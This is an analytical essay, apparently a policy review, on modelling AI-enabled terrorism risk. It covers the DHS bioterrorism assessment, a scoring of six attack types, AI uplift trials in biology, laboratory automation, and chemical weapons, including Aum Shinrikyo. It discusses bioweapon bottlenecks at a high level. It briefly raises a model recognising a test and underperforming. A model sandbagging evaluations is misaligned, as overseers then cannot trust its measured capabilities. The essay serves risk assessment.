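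The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support. The department had also divided the final figures for the 28 risks by an undisclosed number so that they added up to one. Without that number, nobody could recover the expected deaths or use them to compare bioterrorism with other threats, and such comparisons are the main reason to have a common unit. The department replied in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that it would adopt the credible recommendations.

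Better statisticians could have avoided most of these faults. A deeper problem is that the tree treated the terrorists' decisions as chance events, like the failure of a pump. If a burglar has a 10% chance of getting in through the door and a 20% chance through the back window, an analyst who assumes the burglar picks at random puts the chance of a break-in at 15% and predicts that bars on the window will cut it to 5%. But a burglar who knows the odds will choose the window and succeed 20% of the time. Once the bars go up, that burglar will switch to the door and succeed 10% of the time, twice as often as the analyst predicted.

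Cyber criminals also change their methods, so analysts can make the same mistake about them. But cyber criminals attack so often that analysts can see the change in the next year's figures and correct the model. Analysts who make a mistaken assumption about bioterrorists may have no later attack to learn from.

Reactor methods don't help estimate the number of attempts either. Engineers can learn from operating experience how often equipment fails, but nobody can test a terrorist's intentions. The analogy supports estimating the chance of success stage by stage, but gives much less support for multiplying the result by a number of attempts.

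Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. For misuse, a developer might estimate the yearly cost of phishing and ransomware but adopt a flat rule against any model that could help someone start a pandemic, however small the estimated chance.

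With a flat rule, a developer doesn't have to guess how many people will try. But an engineering guarantee requires a system whose behaviour follows from its design, and Touzet and colleagues concede that today's AI models are too opaque for that, so they call for research into provably safe ones. In the meantime, a developer with a flat rule would still have to judge whether a particular model could give that kind of help. For biological attacks, that judgement would depend on the same laboratory trials and expert guesses.

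## The case for sorting threats by their structure, whatever the weapon

A developer could estimate the yearly cost of phishing and adopt a flat rule against helping anyone start a pandemic, but neither approach obviously suits a computer worm. A worm is a cyber weapon, but it spreads from victim to victim much as a disease does, and serious outbreaks are so rare that last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Supporters of the third view conclude that threats should be grouped by features such as what holds the attacker back and whether the harm spreads by itself, rather than divided into cyber attacks and CBRN weapons.

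Chin argues that sorting threats by structure is practical because countermeasures often depend on a feature of the threat, whatever the weapon. Chin recommends checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use to counter deliberate misuse, which makes sense for both nerve agents and malware. Ordinary risk analysis is enough where a cause leads directly to its effect, but a threat with feedback loops or cascading failures needs methods designed for complex systems.

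However, Chin scores all CBRN weapons together, so they count as linear and as having "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences stay mostly with the people directly involved. That describes a contagious pathogen poorly, because every infected person can infect others, and most of the victims may live nowhere near the attack. Sorting threats by structure requires scoring particular attacks, because a weapon category can contain very different ones.

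### Six attacks scored on five features

The features that matter most for modeling an attack include whether it has a physical bottleneck (materials or hands-on skill), whether attempts are rare, whether the harm spreads by itself after the attacker stops, and whether defenders are slow. Attempts count as rare if a year brings too few successes to show a trend. For example, Anterola and colleagues assumed six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, and chance alone would often move that number by two or three. Defenders count as slow if they need months or more to make the same attack much less likely to work again.

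The remaining feature is whether victims' losses are correlated, meaning that one cause harms many people together. Suppose 1,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing their savings this year. If fraudsters target them separately, about ten households will lose their savings, usually between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 use the same uninsured bank, which has a 1% chance of collapsing, they will all lose their savings in one year out of 100 on average, and none will in the other years. The average is ten households a year in both cases, but the bank's collapse, like the catastrophic plot, is too rare to leave a steady record to learn from.

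| Attack | Physical bottleneck? | Attempts rare? | Spreads by itself? | Losses correlated? | Defenders slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing | No (labour) | No | No | No | No |
| Self-spreading worm | No (rare expertise) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack on critical infrastructure | No (rare expertise) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic-chemical release | Yes (materials, delivery) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
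| Contagious pathogen | Yes (laboratory skill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear device | Yes (fissile material) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These scores are rough judgements, and specialists could dispute several. A worm's losses are correlated because its victims typically run the same flawed software. Defenders against it count as fast because a software company can often release a fix within days, though many owners take far longer to install it. The operator of a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown before replacing vulnerable equipment, and a new vaccine takes months at best.

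On these scores, the worm differs from phishing on three features and from the pathogen on two. The attack on infrastructure also differs from phishing on three, but from the chemical release only in its bottleneck. So two of the three cyber cases are more like a CBRN weapon than like phishing.

Some researchers already group threats in a similar way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses biological weapons and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure together, under terrorism. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) assesses the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a single class, but acknowledges that uncertainty is particularly large for biological attacks.

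Ordinary bombings and shootings also fall on the unexpected side. They need physical weapons, but they resemble phishing in most ways because they are frequent, they don't spread, and each has its own victims. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich describes her interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said they had used major AI systems to learn to use captured weapons, study failed attacks and improve their security. None of this has yet led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI companies fear, but Juelich argues that small gains can add up to a more effective organisation.

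CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which is close to how analysts describe AI's effect on fraud. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional threats about as seriously as CBRN ones, partly because a major attack could provoke heavy-handed regulation.

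### A joint forecast for cyber, biological and chemical terrorism

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a project has already failed and ask why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies the idea to cyber, biological and chemical terrorism together. It notes that AI developers and government AI institutes in the UK and the US now regard an AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one. The same mistake can matter for several weapons, because a badly safeguarded model could help a hacker as well as a poisoner.

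In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his colleagues took these figures from definitions in certain AI laws. A worm or an attack on a power grid could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but no single phishing email could, however much phishing costs in a year. The definition therefore separates phishing from the other cyber attacks, as the scores above do. The paper does not cover nuclear weapons.

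Casper and his colleagues end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur and two hypothetical scenarios. In the interview, Casper says he thinks analysts can predict the form of the attack and the type of model used. He expects the attack to come from the biological, chemical and cyber risks that already worry companies and governments. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model (one available only through its developer).

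Casper reasons that the developer of a closed model can limit what the model learns, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and watch for suspicious users. He thinks that combining all these safeguards makes a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable options. Most of these safeguards work the same way for every weapon, but limiting what the model learns does not, since a developer has to decide, for example, which biological research to leave out of the training data.

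A mass-casualty bombing planned with AI would count against Casper's first expectation, and an attack carried out with a closed, fully safeguarded model would count against the second. But he says only that the type of model is probable, so a single miss would not show that his forecast was unreasonable. Any forecast about how the first attack will happen can be tested only once, and years without an attack are no evidence either way. If the attackers consulted a chatbot but might have managed without it, people may also disagree about whether AI enabled the attack.

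Casper discusses the three kinds of attack together, but he finds the evidence on cyberattacks the strongest. He thinks recent incidents are convincing evidence that models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are superhuman at persistent attacks and at finding software flaws. Because open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about six months, he thinks an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities could arrive by around the end of 2026. He is less certain about biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and there have been no major AI-enabled incidents. His main example is an attack in India in which, he says, the perpetrators consulted AI models about making compounds such as ricin.

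Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is also hard to classify under the usual labels because both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover it. Like a chemical agent, it does not spread from person to person.

### Why "biological" may be too broad a category

Threats also vary within biology, which is another argument for sorting them by structure. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." AI in biology includes at least two sorts of tool. Chatbots gather scattered knowledge and help people solve specific problems, so they could help someone with modest training. Biological design tools, which predict protein structures or the effects of mutations, are hard to use without expertise, so they would mostly help people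 who already have it.

A single threat model for "AI and biological weapons" could therefore describe either a beginner who needs explanations or an expert who wants a better design. The two groups face different bottlenecks, and one is probably much larger than the other. This division may not last, however. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start running the specialised tools for users and explaining the results in ordinary language, which would let beginners use tools that now require an expert.

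Most evaluations also cover only part of the attack chain. Transformer reports that they usually test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, says the operational side of such an attack is less well understood. Some of that work, such as logistics, is shared by biological, chemical and conventional attacks, so one test of whether a model can help with logistics could apply to several kinds of weapon.

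Critics also object to safety teams' usual picture of the attacker as a lone terrorist with a virus. They argue that it draws attention away from states and organised groups, and that tests built around a pandemic virus reveal little about explosives, chemical weapons or biological agents that do not spread, because making those involves different steps. They accuse some companies of publishing pandemic tests without similar detail on chemical or explosive attacks. Less ambitious plots could also provide a warning, since someone who explores a chemical attack may later attempt a biological one.

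Focusing on a single scenario, a terrorist with a virus, has some justification, because the contagious pathogen is the only one of the six cases with a "yes" for every feature and would let a small group do the most harm relative to its resources. The critics' remedy also does not clearly support sorting threats by structure. If each weapon needs its own test because the steps differ, developers will end up with more weapon categories than they have now.

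*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* objects more broadly that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a reason to doubt any list of cases that contains only exotic weapons, including the CBRN half of the table above.

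### How much depends on a single score

Sorting by structure takes more judgement than sorting by weapon. A worm is clearly a cyber weapon, but worms are rare only if the analyst counts just those that spread across the world and leaves out minor ones. If the answer under "attempts rare" were "no", the worm would differ from phishing on two features and from the pathogen on three, which would reverse the conclusion and make it closer to phishing. Chin acknowledges some subjectivity even in deciding what counts as the hazard in a scenario.

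The scores can also go out of date. Attacks on infrastructure are rare today partly because few people have the expertise. Casper thinks models not much more powerful than current ones might be able to run large, coordinated attacks on infrastructure or companies. If attempts became common, an infrastructure attack would be as close to phishing as to a chemical release, differing from each on two scores. A developer would have to repeat the scoring whenever models improved, whereas the weapon labels would stay the same.

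The features also don't capture everything that matters. The chemical release and the nuclear device have identical rows, although one might kill dozens of people and the other could destroy a city centre. A severity column would separate them, but each new yes-or-no column doubles the number of possible combinations. Five columns already allow 32, and a template for each would be far less convenient than one for cyber and one for CBRN.

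The six familiar cases in the table cover only five of the 32 combinations, but the empty ones can still help analysts think of new threats. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot fill in the range of possible catastrophes. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, and combining this work with quantitative analysis. An analyst could start from an empty combination and ask, for instance, what attack would have common attempts and correlated losses. One answer is a swarm of AI agents that keeps trying to break into a software supplier on which thousands of companies depend. Neither a fraud model nor a model of a rare plot would describe that attack well.

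The usual line between cyber and CBRN reappears in one column, where the three cyber cases are the only ones without a physical bottleneck. That column matters most to a developer deciding which abilities to test, because a model can directly supply expertise and labour but not fissile material. The other four columns are more relevant to estimating total harm or deciding how much to learn from past attacks. A developer could therefore keep the weapon categories for choosing tests and use the structural ones for modelling harm, provided that the physical bottleneck does hold attackers back.

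## How much materials and hands-on skill still limit biological attacks

It is hardest to tell whether physical barriers still hold attackers back in the case of biological weapons. Researchers disagree about whether AI still supplies little more than information or has also begun to replace hands-on skill, by coaching people step by step and directing machines that do the work. They have run several experiments on this, but only one large public trial has put novices in a working laboratory.

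### Six stages and their barriers

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, and only planning is limited mainly by information. Acquisition depends on getting materials and passing suppliers' checks. Engineering the agent and preparing it for use depend on tacit laboratory skill. Physical and operational difficulties limit delivery, and institutions such as disease surveillance agencies are the main obstacle to avoiding detection.

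Chatbots help most with planning a biological attack and with the parts of the laboratory work that a person can look up. Biological design tools help most with engineering the agent, and laboratory automation could help with the acquisition and preparation stages. Researchers have no agreed test for preparation or delivery, the stages where Anterola and colleagues think the potential consequences are greatest.

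A shortened chain of steps with invented numbers illustrates why it matters so much which step an attacker gets help with. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning competently, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of delivering the result. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

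| What AI changes | Planning | Materials | Laboratory | Delivery | Whole chain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | none |
| Perfect information | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| Good laboratory coaching | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5 times |
| A second route to materials | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 1.8 times |
| Every stage twice as likely | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 16 times |

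Perfect information would only double the overall chance of success, because planning already succeeded half the time and could rise only to 100%. Coaching that raised the chance of success at the laboratory stage from 10% to 50% would multiply the overall chance by five. AI that doubled the chance at every stage would increase it more than either, so a model that helps a little at every stage can be more dangerous than one that helps a lot at a single stage.

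The table also assumes that planning is fairly easy. Help at one stage can multiply the overall chance of success by at most one divided by that stage's starting probability, so the largest possible gain is 2 times for planning and 10 times for the laboratory. A novice, who might plan competently only 1% of the time, could become up to 100 times more likely to succeed through information alone. The argument that information matters little is therefore much stronger for a trained biologist than for a beginner.

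Anterola and colleagues warn of two ways in which a simple chain can understate the danger. The first is that attackers may have several routes through a stage, as they probably do for acquisition and delivery. If two independent routes each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%, as shown in the table. The gain would be smaller if both routes tended to fail for the same reason, such as lack of money. Anterola and colleagues leave open how many real alternatives attackers have.

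The second is that success at one stage often predicts success at the next. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and always gets through two laboratory stages, while the other nine always fail at both. An analyst who measures each stage separately finds a 10% success rate at each and multiplies the two rates to get 1%. The true rate of passing both is 10%, because the same groups pass each stage. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of success at each stage for a particular type of attacker who has already completed the earlier ones.

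### Tests on paper and on screen

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an experiment in which teams playing attackers wrote plans using the internet, either with or without a chatbot. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to Anterola and colleagues. The chatbots dated from 2023 at the latest, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. RAND also graded each plan as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI helped with some stages and hindered others.

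Models have since become much better at answering laboratory questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test combines text and images and gives credit only when the test-taker selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic reported scores of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 59% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

Novices can get much of this ability from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, against 5% for novices who had only the internet. If the scoring was comparable, the novices with AI did better than the average expert. Across all the computer-based biology tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

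Companies have run few trials of longer tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one such trial at Anthropic and none at six other AI developers. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

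Anthropic also runs a harder trial, in which PhD-level experts write out the full laboratory procedure for recreating a difficult virus. Experts using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as a control group that had only the internet. The ratio rose to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but scores fell with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said in advance that scores more than twice the control group's would be an important signal.

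The simplest explanation for the fall may be the time Anthropic allowed. It gave the groups two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. The table lists the models by time allowed instead of release date, using figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | Days allowed | Average score | Critical errors (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
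| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

More time was associated with higher scores and fewer errors in every case. Three trials are far too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of the model, but they give no good reason to think Opus 4.6 was a worse assistant. Anterola and colleagues mention another possibility, that a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform.

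The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is also uncertain. Anthropic originally reported an average score of 0.67 for Opus 4.5 and later gave 0.61. If the control group's score stayed the same, the uplift with the lower score would be about 1.8, no higher than for Opus 4. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic published these uplift figures without confidence intervals and that the samples were small.

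A later model, Mythos Preview, did better. *RSP Evaluations*, an April 2026 summary of Anthropic's tests, reports an average of 4.3 critical errors, though no participant produced a complete procedure. That average would have met Anthropic's earlier threshold of fewer than 4.5 errors, which it treated as an important signal, but it is far above the limit of 1.8 that Anthropic had adopted by the Opus 4.6 trial. Anthropic considers the stricter limit closer to the difficulties of turning a written procedure into physical work.

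The tighter limit is defensible because Anthropic thinks a single critical error would probably make a procedure fail. But it still measures writing, and Anthropic cautions that success at writing procedures may correlate poorly with success at carrying them out.

### Novices in a working laboratory

The best evidence on carrying out the laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the usual safety filters. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

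The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received training only in safety and, before the draw, in how to use AI models. They chose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

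Hong and colleagues' main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

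Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. If the gain compounded across three tasks, AI would multiply the chance of completing all of them by nearly 3 (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). The model's direct estimate for completing all three central tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

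The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, but better evidence against the very large effects that the written tests might suggest.

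The participants' ratings and results also weigh against the expectation that AI would replace a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

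The trial provided supplies and a laboratory for free, so it did not test how hard these are for a novice to get. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and separated the tasks from one another, so nobody had to take one product through the whole sequence. These choices bias the trial toward overstating how well a lone novice would do. But the participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study in between, limits a determined attacker would not accept. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the trial's two funders, both of which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

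### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the classic account of tacit knowledge, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that developing biological weapons is slow and difficult even for states with large budgets, because the know-how belongs to experienced people and their teams, and that better documents therefore do not make an outsider competent.

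Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this premise in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey report that current models can guide users through recovering a live virus. If they are right, much of the supposedly tacit skill consists of details that nobody had written down in one place, and a model can supply them. Their claim is about the quality of the guidance, though, and the laboratory trial more directly addresses whether a novice could follow it.

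Its results don't fit either account neatly. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle to grow cells, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without AI. Some of that skill is evidently easier to learn from videos or repeated attempts than the classic account implies.

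DNA assembly went badly partly because participants lacked accurate information. The task depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and supplies, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. A more accurate model could fix this without improving anyone's hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues note that AI tools built for biology have since reduced such errors, so at least part of the barrier they measured may already be lower.

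A novice also has trouble noticing when a model is wrong. An expert can discard a bad suggestion and ask a better question, which may be why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped Hong and colleagues' beginners. If so, AI's usefulness depends partly on hands-on skill, and people who already have that skill may gain the most. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is consistent with this. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judges that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons.

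Anthropic says the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit skill important, but some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated. According to Transformer, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, so a shortage of skill cannot be the only reason attacks are rare, and a shortage of willing attackers must be another.

### Machines that do the work

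*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, argued for measuring what models know even if materials and equipment are the real bottleneck, because laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology laboratories might remove that bottleneck. The same trends could also reduce an attacker's need to learn hands-on skills that are hard to write down.

Automation has advanced since then. Anterola and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, which helps people without expertise design gene-editing experiments, and the Virtual Lab, whose AI-led pipeline designed 92 small antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus. Researchers then tested the fragments in a laboratory. Another system, LabOS, connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so that they can assist with laboratory work in real time. The glasses come close to an assistant that watches a person's hands and corrects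 their mistakes. None of these projects comes near a complete attack, and Anterola and colleagues claim only that materials and skill are still barriers, but weakening ones.

AI agents may also make specialised software easier to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an agent can do this without advancing the science, by preparing inputs, writing scripts and interpreting results for the user. The paper cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The Forum also expects that agents could eventually plan experiments and send them to cloud laboratories, commercial facilities where customers order experiments over the internet.

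AI agents are still unreliable on long projects. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic asked models to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In two runs, an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and then nothing, mainly because it spent hours checking its own work. Each model ran only once or twice, and the task was design, the part of biology that most resembles software.

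Biological harm, unlike cyber harm, still depends on physical work. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio therefore expects the risk to grow gradually, with no single clear line at which a model becomes dangerous. SecureBio's index of biological ability, which includes tests of laboratory troubleshooting and of writing code for laboratory machines, has risen with successive generations of models.

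Automation may also replace one barrier with another. An attacker who uses a cloud laboratory does not need to learn the hands-on skill, but has to deal with an institution that has staff, customer records and a reputation to protect. In the invented chain, suppose automation raises the laboratory stage's chance of success from 10% to 50%, but half of all malicious customers fail the laboratory's checks. The whole chain then becomes 2.5 times as likely to succeed, compared with five times without checks. The remaining protection depends on how many such laboratories check customers seriously, and on whether cheap robots eventually let people avoid using these laboratories.

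### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The most obvious gap is the lack of a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5 because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the later Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but notes that this judgement relied heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the judgement.

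A new trial would have to be much larger, or use tasks that more novices can finish. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Training participants more thoroughly to use AI would help separate what the models can do from what beginners get out of them. Adding a third group with smart glasses or automated equipment could test whether these tools make up for missing skill.

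The results could change minds on both sides. If much better models again multiplied the success rate by only about 1.4, with a narrow interval this time, it would be hard to blame faulty information, and the classic account of tacit skill would look stronger. If they raised completion from 7% to 30%, the difficulty of the laboratory stages would no longer provide much reassurance, even though most novices would still fail.

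Such a trial would not show how hard it is to get materials or deliver an agent. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on a way to get the stage-by-stage expert estimates that Anterola and colleagues want. Researchers could also test harmless substitutes for some of the physical work. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that officials keep key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks confidential, and testing is often illegal because the weapons are so dangerous. Public data is therefore likely to remain scarcest for the stages that matter most to the argument.

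## How chemical and nuclear weapons differ from biological ones

Hong and colleagues' trial mainly tested hands-on laboratory skill, which analysts usually treat as the main obstacle to a biological attack. A threat model for chemical or nuclear weapons has to give that skill less weight. The harm from a chemical attack depends on how much agent the attacker can make and deliver, and a nuclear attack depends almost entirely on getting fissile material. AI therefore does not help an attacker equally with all the threats grouped under the abbreviation CBRN.

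### Why quantity matters for chemical weapons

An attacker who has enough of a chemical agent to injure 100 people would need roughly a thousand times as much to injure 100,000, and a way to expose that many people to it. By contrast, if 100 people catch a contagious disease and each case infects two others, the tenth round of infection alone adds 102,400 cases (100 × 2¹⁰) without any more work by the attacker. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the size of the first release still matters much less than it does for a chemical.

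For a contagious pathogen, a developer mainly needs to know whether a model could help someone produce any working agent. A small amount of a chemical agent might kill a few people, but a catastrophe would require producing and delivering far more. A model that helps only with small amounts is still dangerous, but the harm it could enable is limited.

Chemical weapons also require quantities of material that authorities can monitor. Microbes multiply, so a large culture can grow from a tiny sample, but making a large amount of a chemical agent takes a roughly proportional amount of precursors, the chemicals that go into making it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that certain compounds and precursors have long been restricted, although most of the debate about research with harmful uses has concerned biology.

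*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) explains that the main treaties reflect this difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes precursors in its definition of a chemical weapon, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that member states comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system.

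By 2022, the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 99% of the chemical weapons that states had declared, which left terrorists with far fewer to steal. According to the OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), its staff also regularly visit military and industrial sites around the world. This protection depends on funding. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported restoring the number of industry inspections to 241.

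### One cult, three kinds of weapon

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, pursued biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which makes it a rare case for comparing them. Its members included trained scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced, and it had enough money to buy a remote property in Australia, where it tested sarin, a nerve agent. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult's biological weapons programme was the most extensive known outside governments.

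| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cult did | Botulinum toxin from 1990, then anthrax | Sarin and other agents, in earnest from 1993 | Asked post-Soviet scientists and officials about buying or making a weapon |
| Main obstacles | Harmless strains and toxin, contamination, delivery | Production in quantity, delivery | No weapon or material obtained |
| Known human harm | None | 20 deaths and thousands of people ill, in two attacks | None |

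The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes how little the cult's biological attacks achieved. In 1990, the cult sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near targets such as the Imperial Palace and US military bases, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. When members released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell. The sarin attacks, on Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995, caused all the deaths in the table.

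The fullest account of Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former members. It was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, argues that the two kinds of weapon require different skills. He says growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained chemists can "follow the recipe". The cult could also buy the equipment and materials for sarin on the open market.

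However, the cult's staff were not equally suited to the two tasks. Its leading biologist was a virologist with little experience of making dangerous strains of bacteria. A cult with an expert bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist might have done better with anthrax than with sarin, so the comparison does not fully separate the difficulty of each weapon from the skill of the staff.

The cult's behaviour also hindered its weapons work. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara, and shelved the programmes several times for fear of the police. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is badly suited to the scientific judgement that biological weapons require. Chemical weapons require such judgement too, but the cult's chemists succeeded, which suggests that the biological work was harder as well as worse managed.

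The cult had designed a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, nearly enough for a battlefield. But in late 1994 the plant was out of production, and the cult failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it. The cult could make enough sarin to kill people but could not sustain production on the scale it wanted, which fits the argument that quantity is the main constraint on chemical attacks.

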